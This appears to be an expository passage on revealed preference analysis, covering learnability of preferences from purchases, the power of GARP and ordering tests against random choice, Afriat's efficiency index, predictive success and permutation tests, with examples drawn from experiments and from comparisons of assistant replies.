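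The basic PAC guarantee assumes that the person's preference belongs to the model. Balduzzi (2014), in *Falsifiable ⇒ Learnable*, drops this assumption and measures the share of possible answer patterns that a theory rules out. If that share approaches 100 percent as data accumulate, some strategy will eventually predict the answers about as well as the theory can fit them in hindsight. A theory can therefore be falsifiable and learnable but still wrong. For example, if the best linear reward function agrees with only 70 percent of a user's choices, the strategy will approach 70 percent accuracy.

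The guarantee also covers only comparisons like the ones the analyst sampled. If a developer fits a reward model and then trains a language model to score highly on it, the language model's replies change, and the guarantee doesn't cover how accurately the reward model judges the new ones.

### Learning from purchases

In 2006 Beigman and Vohra asked how many purchases an analyst must observe to predict a shopper's future ones. If the model allows every utility function that rises with the amount of each good, no finite number guarantees useful predictions for every distribution of budgets. This result uses the *fat-shattering dimension* because purchases are quantities, not two-way answers. *Finite Tests from Functional Characterizations* (Gauthier, Malhotra and Troccoli Moretti, 2022) describes this dimension as the equivalent of VC dimension for real-valued functions.

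Assuming that utility is concave doesn't help, because Afriat's theorem shows that any finite set of purchases the larger model allows also fits a concave utility function. Zadimoghaddam and Roth (2012), in *Efficiently Learning from Revealed Preference*, note that utility functions built by methods like Afriat's tend to overfit. These functions take as long to describe as the purchases themselves, with a separate formula for each purchase.

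Beigman and Vohra also found that prediction becomes possible if purchases can't jump suddenly when budgets change. Gauthier, Malhotra and Troccoli Moretti (2026), in *A Frequentist Approach to Revealed Preference Analysis*, give a version for ℓ goods in which a small change in prices or income changes purchases by at most L times as much. To bring the average distance between predicted and actual bundles below ε with probability 1 − δ, it is enough to observe a number of purchases of the order of

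(1/ε²) × [ln²(1/ε) × (L/ε)^(ℓ+1) + ln(1/δ)].

Because the number of goods is in the exponent, halving the permitted error multiplies the main term, ignoring logarithms, by 32 with two goods and by 8,192 with ten. The analyst must also know L, draw the budgets independently at random, and observe purchases without error. Gauthier and colleagues, who use the bound to calculate the power of rationality tests, acknowledge that L may be hard to determine in practice.

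Far fewer purchases are enough if the analyst assumes a specific form of utility. Zadimoghaddam and Roth consider a shopper whose utility is a weighted sum of the quantities of n goods, with a limited supply of each. This shopper buys the good with the highest value per pound first, then the next, until the money or the goods run out. If they buy up the coffee before touching the tea when coffee costs twice as much, a unit of coffee must be worth at least twice as much to them as a unit of tea. Each purchase therefore sets limits on the ratios between values, and the algorithm uses these limits to predict the next one. It needs a number of purchases of the order of

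n² ln(n²/δ) / δ,

where δ is both the permitted share of wrong predictions and the probability of failing to achieve it.

Zadimoghaddam and Roth left open whether the number of purchases needed had to grow with the square of the number of goods. Balcan, Daniely and colleagues (2014) showed in *Learning Economic Parameters from Revealed Preferences* that it doesn't. For d goods and a permitted error of ε, the number is of the order of d/ε, apart from logarithmic factors, and no method can do better in general. Doubling the number of goods therefore roughly doubles the number of purchases instead of quadrupling it. If the shopper wants goods only in fixed proportions, such as two slices of bread for each slice of cheese, one purchase is enough for any number of goods, because it reveals the proportions.

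These results assume that the shopper always chooses the best affordable bundle and faces budgets drawn from one fixed distribution. If a seller uses the predictions to set unusual prices, the resulting budgets may fall outside that distribution, and the guarantee would no longer apply. Balcan and colleagues allow for a shopper who departs from linear utility on a small share of occasions, but they still assume that the budgets come from one distribution.

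The numbers for purchases also don't apply directly to comparisons between replies. In *Recovering Utility*, Chambers, Echenique and Lambert (2023) point out that results about demand do not carry over to settings such as choices between two options under uncertainty. A purchase shows that the shopper found nothing better among all the bundles they could afford, whereas a comparison rules out only one alternative.

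## Power against random choice

Only two of the sixteen possible patterns of answers to the four comparisons contradict the assistant's model of three weighted features. A user who tossed a coin for every answer would therefore pass this test seven times in eight. The *power* of a test is the probability that it rejects a model when some stated alternative is true, so this test has a power of 12.5 percent against coin tossing.

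Suppose we initially think a user is equally likely to follow the model without mistakes or to answer at random. If the user passes the test, the probability that they follow the model rises only from 50 to 53 percent. Passing a test with 98 percent power would raise it to 98 percent.

### Becker's consumer and Bronars's index

The usual alternative comes from the economist Gary Becker, who in 1962 imagined consumers with no preferences. As Peck (2006) explains in *A Quick Look at Becker's Irrational Consumer*, they choose at random among the bundles they can afford, each equally likely. Becker studied the demand curves such consumers would produce. If there are two goods, a consumer who picks a random point on the budget line spends, on average, half the money on each. With m to spend, they buy on average m/(2p) of a good priced at p, which falls as the price rises. A downward-sloping demand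 curve is therefore no evidence that consumers are maximising anything.

In 1987 Stephen Bronars used Becker's consumer to measure the power of tests of GARP. *Becker random behavior and the as-if defense of rational choice theory* surveys six experiments that use the same benchmark. The procedure works for any model and any menus, and revpref's *Computes the Bronars power index for a given axiom*, a manual page for a software package, describes the version for budgets:

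1. Take the menus that the person actually faced.
2. Pick an option at random from each menu. If the menu is a budget, pick a random bundle that uses up the money.
3. Run the same test on these simulated choices as on the person's real ones.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 many times. The software does so 1,000 times unless told otherwise.
5. Divide the number of simulated sets of choices that fail by the total number.

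The result is Bronars's index. With 1,000 simulations, it will usually be within about three percentage points of the true power.

Some cases need no simulation, such as the shopper who has 4 to spend at prices (2, 1) and again at prices (1, 2). The two purchases violate GARP only if each falls in the third of its budget line that lies inside the other budget. A random shopper makes both choices there with probability 1/3 × 1/3, so the power is about 11 percent. If the shopper instead has 10 to spend on the second trip, the lines don't cross and the power is zero.

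Tests applied to the same experiment can differ enormously in how often random choices would pass them. *Revealing Choice Bracketing* (2020) studies whether people consider several decisions together or one at a time. One of its tests uses only two of the decisions, and random choices would pass it 43 percent of the time. They would pass its most demanding test about once in ten million attempts.

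### Orderings and loops

For comparisons between replies, we can calculate the power exactly. There are n(n − 1)/2 pairs among n replies, and a coin tosser is equally likely to produce any of the 2^(n(n−1)/2) patterns of answers. Each of the n! rankings produces a different pattern, so random answers form an ordering with probability

n! / 2^(n(n−1)/2).

| Replies | Comparisons | Possible patterns | Patterns that fit an ordering | Power |
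|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 3 | 8 | 6 | 25% |
| 4 | 6 | 64 | 24 | 62.5% |
| 5 | 10 | 1,024 | 120 | 88% |
| 6 | 15 | 32,768 | 720 | 98% |

If the comparisons form a single loop of k pairs, only two of the 2^k possible choice patterns are cyclic, one in each direction. The power is therefore 2^(1−k), which is 25 percent for three pairs, 3 percent for six and 0.2 percent for ten.

The arrangement of the questions can matter more than their number. Here are four ways to use fifteen comparisons:

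| Arrangement | Independent loops | Power |
|---|---|---|
| Fifteen pairs with no reply in common | 0 | 0% |
| Fifteen replies compared in a ring | 1 | 0.006% |
| Five separate groups of three replies, with every pair compared in each | 5 | 76% |
| Every pair among six replies | 10 | 98% |

In the third row, random answers pass only if they avoid a cycle in all five groups, which happens with probability 0.75⁵, or 24 percent.

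### Weighted features

For a model that adds up d weighted features, the equivalent result is a counting theorem that Thomas Cover published in 1965. It assumes that the differences between the compared replies are in *general position*, meaning that any d of them are linearly independent. Random answers to N comparisons, where N is at least d, then fit some set of weights with probability

2^(1−N) × [C(N−1, 0) + C(N−1, 1) + … + C(N−1, d−1)],

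where C(N−1, k) is the number of ways to choose k things from N − 1.

With two features, we can draw any set of weights as an arrow from the centre of a circle. Only the arrow's direction matters, because doubling both weights changes no choice. Each comparison corresponds to a line through the centre, and arrows on opposite sides of the line predict opposite answers. N comparisons cut the circle into 2N slices. All the arrows in a slice predict the same answers, so the model can fit 2N of the 2^N possible patterns of answers. With ten comparisons, that is 20 out of 1,024.

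With three features, each arrow points to a place on a sphere, and each comparison cuts the sphere in half along a circle. Three comparisons make eight regions, one for each pattern of answers. The circle for a fourth comparison crosses each of the earlier circles twice, so they divide it into six arcs. Each arc splits one region in two, making 8 + 6 = 14 regions, so fourteen of the sixteen possible patterns for the assistant's four comparisons fit and two don't. Cover's formula comes from repeating this step for more comparisons and more features.

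The formula also gives the probability of getting fewer than d heads in N − 1 tosses of a fair coin. This probability is exactly one half when there are twice as many comparisons as features. For a model with ten features, the figures are as follows.

| Comparisons | Random answers that fit | Power |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 100% | 0% |
| 11 | 99.9% | 0.1% |
| 15 | 91% | 9% |
| 20 | 50% | 50% |
| 30 | 3% | 97% |

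The model can fit any set of answers to ten comparisons. With eleven, some sets of answers contradict it, but random answers do so with a probability of only 1 in 1,024.

The change becomes more abrupt as the number of features grows. A model with 1,000 features can almost always fit random answers to 1,800 comparisons, but almost never random answers to 2,200. A perfect fit to 1,500 comparisons would therefore be no evidence for the model, even though there are more answers than weights.

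An analyst can get much more power by choosing the pairs than by using pairs in general position. If the options in each of two pairs differ only in brevity, two of the four possible answer patterns contradict the model, so power reaches 50 percent after two comparisons. With three features and pairs in general position, it takes six.

### Children against chance

In *GARP for Kids*, Harbaugh and colleagues asked participants to choose one bundle of crisps and juice from each of eleven lists, which contained three to seven bundles each. They compared these choices with those of two kinds of simulated random chooser. One kind picked from each list with equal probabilities, and the other picked each bundle as often as the real participants had. They simulated 10,000 sets of choices of each kind and counted how many of the eleven choices in each set were involved in a GARP violation.

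| Group | Average number of choices involved in a violation |
|---|---|
| 31 seven-year-olds | 4.3 |
| 42 eleven-year-olds | 2.1 |
| 55 undergraduates | 2.0 |
| Random, using participants' frequencies | 8.3 |
| Random, equal probabilities | 8.9 |

Only 2 percent of the simulated choosers that used the participants' frequencies had no violations, compared with 26 percent of the seven-year-olds (eight of 31). If each child had a 2 percent chance of having no violations, the probability that eight or more would have none would be less than one in a million.

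The children who failed weren't choosing at random either. On average, nearly six of their choices were involved in a violation, compared with more than eight for simulated random choosers who failed. Harbaugh and colleagues warn against concluding that only a quarter of seven-year-olds can choose rationally, because children who passed this test might fail a harder one.

### Pass rates in household data

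When many people take a test, we need to compare their pass rate with the rate for random choices. Reinhard Selten proposed subtracting one from the other:

predictive success = r − a,

where r is the share of people who pass and a, the "area", is the share of possible behaviour that would pass. As Demuynck (2015) explains in *Statistical inference for measures of predictive success*, researchers who study purchases usually estimate a as one minus Bronars's index. The measure runs from −1 to 1, and zero means that people pass no more often than random choosers.

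*Theory as Data Compression* (Cueva, 2026) explains why Selten subtracted a from r. He compared alternative measures by asking which theory would score best under each. Dividing r by a would favour a theory that predicts only the most common outcome, and dividing r − a by 1 − a would favour one that rules out only the least common. Under subtraction, the best theory allows exactly those outcomes that are more common than average.

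Beatty and Crawford (2011), in *How Demanding Is the Revealed Preference Approach to Demand?*, applied the measure to household spending, where a high pass rate may mean only that the conditions are "so undemanding that almost anything goes". Their data came from a large, nationally representative panel of Spanish consumers, according to their 2010 working paper. They concluded that taking the area into account can radically change our view of how well the theory performs.

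Demuynck's figures, also from Spanish households, show how large the change can be. Demuynck tested four models on purchases of fourteen kinds of goods by 671 households, all of which bought tobacco in each of eight consecutive quarters. The table gives each model's predictive success and the pass rates that the published results imply.

| Model | Households that pass | Random choices that pass | Predictive success |
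|---|---|---|---|
| Maximises the same utility function each quarter (GARP) | 92% | 91% | 0.012 |
| Plans spending over time | 0.1% | 0.02% | 0.001 |
| Plans, with last quarter's smoking affecting this quarter's tastes | 26% | 23% | 0.033 |
| Plans, with an addiction that builds up and wears off | 53% | 38% | 0.151 |

The first model has the highest pass rate, with almost every household passing. But the 95 percent confidence interval for its predictive success runs from −0.008 to 0.033, so these households may be no more consistent with GARP than random shoppers. Only one household passes the simple planning model, yet that model's predictive success isn't significantly different from the first model's. The addiction model has the highest predictive success, although nearly half the households fail it.

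A low score for GARP does not show that these households lack stable preferences. People with perfectly stable preferences would all pass, but if 91 percent of random choices also passed, their score could not exceed 0.09. The budgets were too undemanding to distinguish stable preferences from random choice.

Cueva objects to how Selten's measure weighs the pass rate against area. Recording someone's answers to all fifteen comparisons among six replies takes fifteen binary digits. If the answers follow an ordering, naming that ordering out of the 720 possible takes only about nine and a half. Cueva's method adds fifteen more digits for anyone who doesn't fit, so the ordering model shortens the record only if more than 63 percent of people pass, whereas Selten's measure is positive once the pass rate exceeds 2.2 percent. In an experiment on cooperation that Cueva reanalyses, the best theory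 that only divides outcomes into allowed and forbidden has positive predictive success but makes the record longer. Both methods treat all failures alike, so a user who makes one slip in fifteen comparisons counts the same as one who tosses a coin for each.

### Models that random data never fit exactly

Selten's measure breaks down when a model predicts exact numbers. Suppose people state the guaranteed sum they would accept in place of each of fifty lotteries, and a formula with three adjustable parameters predicts those sums. Random sums will never match the formula exactly, so the formula's area is zero and its power appears to be 100 percent. Yet the formula might come within a few pence of almost any set of answers. Einsiedler (2026), in *Comparing the Empirical Content of Economic Theories*, notes that the measure rates every such formula as maximally restrictive.

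In *How Flexible is that Functional Form?*, Fudenberg, Gao and Liang (2020) propose measuring how closely a model can approximate random data. They simulate many sets of answers, fit the model to each, and divide its error by the error of a simple benchmark with no adjustable parameters. The average of these ratios is the model's *restrictiveness*. It is zero if the model fits every set perfectly and one if it never does better than the benchmark.

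They applied this to cumulative prospect theory, in which people distort probabilities and treat gains and losses differently. A three-parameter version predicted real valuations of fifty lotteries almost as well as possible, but it also fitted the simulated valuations well. A model of how people play unfamiliar games fitted real data much better than most simulated data, which it fitted badly, so its success is stronger evidence that it has found a real regularity. *Using Machine Learning to Generate, Clarify, and Improve Economic Models* (2025) suggests deciding whether an extra parameter is worthwhile by comparing the gain in accuracy with the loss in restrictiveness.

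An analyst can also make a flexible formula rule out more behaviour by limiting its parameters to plausible values in advance. Einsiedler finds that the formulas of three theories of risky choice rule out little behaviour by themselves, but that restricting them to parameter values found in earlier studies rules out most of the rest. Similarly, a developer could use earlier users' choices to set a range for the weight on brevity before testing the model on new users.

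### Harder opponents than a coin

A test that is good at detecting random choice can be useless for detecting other ways of choosing that ignore what the options are worth. Suppose a user compares every pair among six replies and always picks the one on the left. If the software decides at random which reply goes on the left, the user's answers amount to coin tosses, and the test will detect them 98 percent of the time. If the software always orders the replies alphabetically by filename, the answers form a perfect ordering, and the test will never detect them.

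The test for children had this weakness. Harbaugh and colleagues always listed the bundles in descending order of juice boxes, so that participants could take them in quickly. A child who circled the top item on every list would have passed, and the results would not have distinguished that child from one who loved juice. High power against random choice would not reveal this problem. *Concave Rationalization with an Ideal Point* (2024) describes a survey design in which none of the 100 random datasets simulated for each participant was fully consistent. This rules out uniform random choice as an explanation for a pass, but not a habit of picking the end of every budget line.

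Andreoni, Gillen and Harbaugh (2013), in *The Power of Revealed Preference Tests*, object that uniform random choice doesn't reflect where people actually choose. If budget lines cross where nobody wants to buy, the test will probably miss people who don't maximise utility, even if random choices often fail it. They suggest building a more realistic comparison from the participants' own choices.

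Their simplest method is a *bootstrap*, which draws each simulated choice from those that real participants made on the same budget. Suppose two people each make consistent choices from two crossing budgets. If combining one person's first choice with the other's second produces a violation, and the other three possible combinations do not, the power is 25 percent. If both people choose far from the crossing, no combination produces a violation and the power is zero. Uniform random choice gives a power of about 12 percent in both cases for the budgets in their example.

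Andreoni and colleagues compared these methods on two experiments. In one, 142 people made eight decisions about dividing money between themselves and someone else, at different rates of exchange. In the other, people traded the size of a prize against the probability of winning it.

| Source of the choices | Violate GARP: sharing | Violate GARP: gambles |
|---|---|---|
| Uniform random choice | 75% | 91% |
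| Drawn from all participants | 77% | 75% |
| Drawn mostly from similar participants | 36% | 49% |
| Actual participants | 9% | 44% |

The gambling experiment is clearly more powerful by Bronars's index. The simple bootstrap removes the difference, but it creates unrealistic simulated participants. Some participants in the sharing experiment kept everything and others aimed for equal payments, so mixing their choices produces someone who is selfish on one budget and fair on the next. The method in the third row reduces this problem by giving more weight to participants who made similar choices on the other budgets.

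Against this more realistic benchmark, the sharing experiment still provides good evidence of consistency. Its participants passed 91 percent of the time, compared with 64 percent for the simulated people. For gambles, participants passed 56 percent of the time and simulated people 51 percent. But these gaps depend on how similar the participants used to simulate each person must be, and Andreoni and colleagues say there is no clearly best setting. If the simulated choices come only from nearly identical people, the simulation reproduces the real participants, and the gap disappears however consistent they are.

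Another approach measures how close a person who passed came to failing. The *Afriat power index* is the smallest factor by which we would have to increase the budgets, keeping the purchases the same, to produce a violation. The shopper who bought (0, 4) at prices (2, 1) and (4, 0) at prices (1, 2) spent 4 each time, and the other purchase would have cost 8, so the budgets would have to double and the index is 2. If the shopper had instead bought (1.25, 1.5) and then (1.5, 1.25), each purchase would still have cost 4, but the other would have cost only 4.25. Increasing the budgets by just over 6 percent would then produce a violation, which makes this pass more informative. In the sharing experiment, 71 percent of those who passed had an index of 1, meaning that the slightest increase would have produced a violation. One pair of budgets that cross near the person's choices can produce this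 score, even if the rest are uninformative.

The *optimal placement index* compares a budget's chance of exposing random choice with the highest chance the experimenter could have achieved at the same prices. Suppose a shopper buys (2, 0) for 4 at prices (2, 1), then has 4 to spend at prices (1, 2). A random second purchase has a one-in-three chance of contradicting the first. If the shopper had only 2 to spend, (2, 0) would be just affordable, and any other purchase that used up the money would contradict the first. The original budget therefore has an index of one third. The calculation still assumes that someone without stable preferences would choose uniformly at random from the new budget, so the index helps experimenters choose better budgets but doesn't test against an alternative that is harder to detect.

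## Small departures and tolerance for error

Suppose a user ranks six replies, then compares every pair and answers all but one of the fifteen questions according to that ranking. A test of whether the answers fit some ranking would reject random answers 98 percent of the time. It would detect the single slip less often, because swapping two neighbours in a ranking produces another ranking. Five of the fifteen pairs are neighbours, so if the slip is equally likely to fall on any pair, the test detects it two times in three. If people mostly slip when two replies seem about equally good, the test will usually miss it.

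When the test does detect the slip, it rejects the ordering model outright, even though one ranking still accounts for fourteen of the fifteen answers. An analyst may therefore want to tolerate small departures, but this also makes random answers more likely to pass.

### Afriat's efficiency index

Economists usually measure departures from utility maximisation in money. The most common measure, according to *Does Anxiety Improve Economic Decision-Making?* (2026), is an *efficiency index* that Afriat proposed in 1973. It uses a number e between 0 and 1. Bundle xₜ now counts as revealed preferred to xₛ only if

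e pₜ · xₜ ≥ pₜ · xₛ,

meaning that xₛ would have cost no more than a fraction e of what the shopper spent. Lowering e removes revealed preferences, and with them violations of GARP. The index is the level of e below which no violation remains.

Suppose a shopper has 4 to spend on each of two trips. The shopper buys (1.4, 1.2) at prices (2, 1) and (1.2, 1.4) at prices (1, 2). On each trip the other bundle would have cost only 3.8, so the purchases violate GARP. But 3.8 is 95 percent of 4, so at any e below 0.95 neither bundle is revealed preferred to the other. The index is 0.95, and we can read this as a shopper who wastes up to 5 percent of each budget. The earlier shopper, who twice spent 4 when the other bundle would have cost 2, has an index of 0.5.

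The index depends on the weakest link in a cycle, because breaking one link is enough. Suppose the shopper buys (2, 0) on the first trip and (1.2, 1.4) on the second. On the first trip, (1.2, 1.4) would again have cost 3.8, but on the second, (2, 0) would have cost only 2. The index is still 0.95, despite the much larger mistake on the second trip.

*How General Are Measures of Choice Consistency?* (2025) describes several alternatives. One is the *money pump index*, which measures how much a trader could extract from the shopper by buying each bundle at the prices where it is cheaper and selling it at the others. It is 0.4 in the first case and 2.2 in the second. The *Houtman-Maks index* is the smallest share of choices we would have to discard to make the rest consistent, which is one half in both cases. Comparisons between replies have no prices, so of these three measures only the Houtman-Maks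 index applies to them directly. However, it can be hard to compute, and *Revisiting the Houtman-Maks Index* (2026) notes that the problem is NP-hard for purchases.

An efficiency index of 1 doesn't guarantee consistency either. *Revealed Rationality* (2026) notes that choices can violate GARP and still have an index of 1 if a bundle the shopper turned down cost exactly as much as the one they bought. Suppose a shopper buys (4, 0) at prices (1, 1), when (0, 4) would also have cost 4. They then buy (0, 4) for 8 at prices (1, 2), when (4, 0) would have cost 4. These purchases violate GARP, but any e below 1 puts (0, 4) outside the first budget and removes the violation, so the index is 1.

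### What tolerance costs

Nobody has established how high the index must be for someone to count as consistent. Cherchye, Demuynck and colleagues (2021) report in *Are consumers rational?* that most studies use 0.90, 0.95 or 0.99, and that Varian suggested 0.95 for reasons he admitted were mainly sentimental.

A threshold that is strict for one set of budgets can be impossible to fail on another. Suppose a shopper has 110 to spend at prices (11, 10) and again at prices (10, 11). The lowest possible index comes from spending everything on the dearer good each time, buying (10, 0) and then (0, 10). The other bundle would have cost 100 each time, so the index is 100/110, or about 0.91. If the shopper picks random points on the two budget lines, the chance of failing is 23 percent for exact GARP, 5 percent at a threshold of 0.95, and zero at 0.90.

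Sippel (1996), in *A Note on the Power of Revealed Preference Tests with Afriat Inefficiency*, measured this loss of power using budgets from a laboratory experiment, a token economy in which 38 people earned and spent tokens, and US national consumption from 1947 to 1987. Sippel generated random purchases 1,000 times for each set of budgets and tested them at eleven thresholds, from 1 down to 0.90. Almost 90 percent of the random purchases passed at 0.95, and more than 97 percent passed at 0.90.

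The national data were a weak test because only two of the 41 annual budgets crossed. But the results were similar in the two experiments, where prices varied a lot and many budgets crossed.

These figures undermine some reports of near-perfect rationality. One analysis of the token economy found that 37 of the 38 participants passed at 0.90 and concluded that their choices were highly consistent with utility theory. Their pass rate, 97 percent, was about the same as that of Sippel's random purchases. The participants may still have had stable preferences, but at that threshold the test could no longer distinguish them from random choosers.

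Tolerance has a similar drawback when people compare replies. Suppose the analyst accepts an ordering if it fits all but at most one answer. We can count how many patterns of answers this rule allows when the user compares every pair.

| Replies | Comparisons | Random answers that fit an ordering exactly | Random answers that fit with at most one exception |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 6 | 37.5% | 100% |
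| 5 | 10 | 12% | 59% |
| 6 | 15 | 2% | 18% |
| 7 | 21 | 0.2% | 3% |

With five replies, allowing one exception turns a fairly demanding test into one that respondents who answer by coin toss usually pass. With seven replies, the test can allow one exception and still reject 97 percent of these respondents.

### People who choose partly at random

Bronars's index assumes that an inconsistent person allocates the whole budget at random. Hjertstrand (2019), in *Power Against Random Expenditure Allocation for Revealed Preference Tests*, considers people who do so with only part of it. Let w be the share of a budget that someone actually spends on a good, and u a randomly drawn share. The simulated share is

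(1 − λ)w + λu,

where λ is the fraction of spending that is random. If someone kept 80 percent of a sum of money and gave away the rest, and the random draw is to keep 20 percent, then with λ = 0.25 the simulated person keeps 65 percent.

Hjertstrand draws a new random share for every budget, converts the results into quantities at the actual prices, and tests them for GARP. Repeating this thousands of times gives the test's power at one value of λ. Doing the same for values from 0 to 1 traces a power curve, which shows how quickly power rises as a person's choices become more random.

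Hjertstrand applied the method to two experiments on sharing money. In the one that Andreoni and colleagues analysed, a main group made eight decisions and a smaller group made eleven. In the other, by Fisman, Kariv and Markovits, 76 participants made fifty decisions each. The table shows average power.

| Fraction of spending that is random | 8 decisions | 11 decisions | 50 decisions |
|---|---|---|---|
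| 10% | 12% | 7% | 41% |
| 30% | 16% | 29% | 62% |
| 50% | 28% | 39% | 80% |
| 70% | 47% | 72% | 91% |
| 100% | 74% | 94% | 98.5% |

The first two columns cover only people whose real choices satisfied GARP. For at least half of those who made eight decisions, the test had zero power even when 20 percent of spending was random. The averages are above zero only because of a minority whose choices happened to lie where small changes cause violations. A test that detects three quarters of completely random choosers can therefore miss nearly everyone who is slightly random.

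Most participants in the fifty-decision experiment violated GARP, so Hjertstrand relaxed each person's budgets by that person's own efficiency index before testing the simulated choices. Power against completely random choice was still 98.5 percent on average, although it varied between people and was only 44 percent for one participant. Sippel's conclusion that analysts should avoid this kind of tolerance altogether therefore seems too strong for experiments with many well-placed budgets.

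The results also depend on the kind of randomness the analyst assumes. In a second version, Hjertstrand centres the random shares on the person's actual ones. The test then has zero power for at least half of the people in the eleven-decision group, even when all their spending is random. This can happen with someone who always keeps everything, because random shares that average 100 percent can't vary. Hjertstrand leaves readers to decide how much randomness should count as small.

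### Putting the burden of proof on consistency

In all these tests, people count as consistent until their choices show otherwise, so weak data favour the model. Cherchye and colleagues instead start from the hypothesis that a person chooses at random, and reject it only if the person's choices are more consistent than random choices would plausibly be.

Their test describes each purchase by the proportions in which the person bought the goods, such as two units of cereal for each unit of milk. A random consumer draws these proportions from some distribution without regard to prices or income. In the paper's example, Ann and Bob live together and toss a coin each week to decide who shops. Ann always buys two units of cereal for each unit of milk, and Bob does the opposite. If the household behaves like this, its proportions could have occurred in any order. The test uses this fact:

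1. Calculate the efficiency index of the real purchases.
2. Shuffle the proportions among the budgets, scaling each purchase to use up the money.
3. Calculate the index of the shuffled purchases.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 for every possible order, or for a large random sample of orders.
5. Find the share of orders with an index at least as high as the real one. If it is 5 percent or less, reject random choice at the 5 percent level.

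A random consumer has at most a 5 percent chance of being wrongly declared consistent at this level, however few purchases there are. The analyst doesn't have to guess how random consumers distribute their spending, because the shuffles reuse the person's own proportions.

In one example with nine purchases, the index is 0.984. Of the 362,880 possible orders, 2.49 percent score at least as high. We can therefore reject random choice at the 5 percent level but not at the 1 percent level. The example would also pass a fixed threshold of 0.95, but that wouldn't show how easily random choice could produce such a high score.

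The number of possible orders also limits what the test can show with few purchases. Three purchases have only six orders, and the real order counts among those that score at least as high as itself, so the share can't fall below one in six. The test needs at least four purchases to reject random choice at the 5 percent level. It therefore can't support utility maximisation with only two purchases, even though two can be enough to contradict it.

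In practice, the test needs more than four choices. Cherchye and colleagues simulated people who had an efficiency index of at least 0.95 and faced prices that varied up to tenfold. They recorded how often the test rejected random choice at the 5 percent level.

| Purchases | Two goods | Eight goods |
|---|---|---|
| 6 | 2% | 22% |
| 8 | 8% | 82% |
| 10 | 44% | 99% |
| 14 | 90% | 100% |
| 20 | 100% | 100% |

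They then applied the test to the fifty-decision sharing experiment, including a second part in which 65 people chose among three goods. They also applied it to the supermarket purchases of 494 US consumers, which covered fourteen types of food over two years and were grouped into at most 26 four-week periods per consumer.

| Data | Random choice rejected at 5% level | Random choice rejected at 1% level |
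|---|---|---|
| Sharing, two goods | 82% of people | 72% of people |
| Sharing, three goods | 92% | 83% |
| Supermarket purchases | 30% | 10% |

Although 84 percent of the supermarket shoppers violated GARP, their median efficiency index was 0.97, which is highly consistent by the usual standard. Yet for 70 percent of the shoppers, the test could not rule out random choice at the 5 percent level. Those shoppers may still have had stable preferences.

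A more restrictive model produced stronger evidence from the same purchases. Cherchye and colleagues assumed that an extra dollar left for other spending is always worth the same to the shopper, which economists call quasi-linear utility. The median index fell to 0.84, but random purchases fitted the model much worse, so the share of shoppers for whom the test rejected random choice rose to 39 percent at the 5 percent level and 24 percent at the 1 percent level.

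The test cannot detect stable preferences in people who ignore prices. Someone who always buys two slices of bread for each slice of cheese has stable preferences, but the proportions are the same in every purchase, so every shuffled order scores as high as the real one. Cherchye and colleagues exclude such preferences by assuming that more of any good is always better.

The same reasoning applies to comparisons, where the starting hypothesis is that the user answers at random. If a user compares every pair among six replies and an ordering fits all but one of the answers, random answers would fit an ordering at least that well 18 percent of the time. That is too often to reject the hypothesis at the usual 5 percent level. With seven replies, the figure is 3 percent, so one exception would still leave good evidence of an ordering.

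### How many purchases reveal a small departure

Hjertstrand, like Cherchye and colleagues, needs a description of random behaviour. Gauthier and colleagues instead ask how many purchases would be needed to detect anyone whose behaviour is far enough from the model, whatever form the departure takes.

The starting point is the exact test, which rejects only if no member of the model could have produced the purchases. This test has *size zero*, meaning it never rejects someone who fits the model. Its only possible error is to pass someone who doesn't fit.

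A person's *choice function* gives the bundle they would buy at every combination of prices and income. Here, the distance between two choice functions is the average distance between their bundles, over budgets drawn from the same distribution as the analyst's sample. A person's distance from the model is the distance between their choice function and the closest one the model allows. Someone who departs from the model only at prices that hardly ever occur is therefore close to it.

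The main result, Theorem 3.1, concerns people more than ε away. It guarantees that with enough purchases, from budgets drawn independently at random, the test rejects any such person with probability at least 1 − δ. The argument takes three steps:

1. With enough purchases, there is a probability of at least 1 − δ that every sufficiently smooth choice function that fits them is within ε of the person's true one.
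2. If the person passes the test, some choice function allowed by the model fits the purchases. By step 1, it is within ε of the true one.
3. But the person is more than ε away from everything the model allows, so this is impossible. The person must fail.

Learnability gives the test its power because data that closely determine a person's behaviour can reveal that a model is wrong. This requires every function that fits the data to be close to the truth, not only the one that a good learning method would pick. Smoothness makes this possible. If purchases change by at most L times as much as prices and income, two choice functions that agree at an observed budget can differ by at most 2Lr at any budget within a distance r of it. When the observed budgets are close enough together, any two such functions that fit the data differ only slightly everywhere.

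We can also use the theorem in reverse, to find the smallest departure that the test is guaranteed to detect with a given number of purchases and a given power. A pass is then evidence that the person is close to the model, but not that the person fits it exactly.

Gauthier and colleagues simulated how many purchases four tests need. Their shoppers buy four goods and would normally spend a fixed share of their budget on each, but the researchers added a disturbance that breaks the symmetry in price effects that utility theory requires. They varied the size of the disturbance from 0.02 to 0.25, simulated 500 shoppers, and found the smallest number of purchases at which each test rejected at least 90 percent of the time.

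The four models were utility maximisation and three special cases of it. *Homotheticity* requires that doubling the budget at the same prices doubles purchases of every good. *Weak separability* requires that preferences among the goods in one group don't depend on the amounts of goods outside it. The test of expected utility used payments in two equally likely states.

The paper summarises the results with regressions of the logarithm of the number of purchases on the size of the departure. It doesn't state the base of the logarithm, but three versions of the regression give similar numbers only if it is natural. The main version then implies roughly these numbers of purchases:

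| Model tested | Departure of 0.02 | Departure of 0.25 |
|---|---|---|
| Utility maximisation | 84 | 27 |
| Weak separability | 30 | 13 |
| Expected utility | 19 | 5 |
| Homotheticity | 11 | 11 |

These figures are points on fitted curves, so they are approximate. For utility maximisation and the smallest departure, the other two versions give 62 and 111 purchases instead of 84. The test of weak separability used only some of the model's implications because the full test is computationally hard. The full test would need the same number of purchases or fewer. Prices also varied more than they usually do in real data, which makes departures easier to detect.

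These numbers show that comparing how often people fail different tests can be misleading. With twenty purchases, a test of expected utility would usually catch a departure that a test of utility maximisation would usually miss. Gauthier and colleagues suggest that GARP may appear to succeed partly because it is poor at detecting small departures, and that expected utility may fail often in experiments partly because its tests are sensitive to negligible ones. We can't put these numbers into the theoretical bound, because the size of the disturbance isn't the distance used in the theorem.

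The theoretical guarantee is harder to use than the simulations might suggest. Gauthier and colleagues describe their theorems mainly as proofs of what finite data can establish, not as procedures to apply directly, because the analyst must know the smoothness constant L and the distribution of budgets. An error in L can greatly change their bound on the number of purchases. With four goods, doubling L multiplies the bound's main term by 32.

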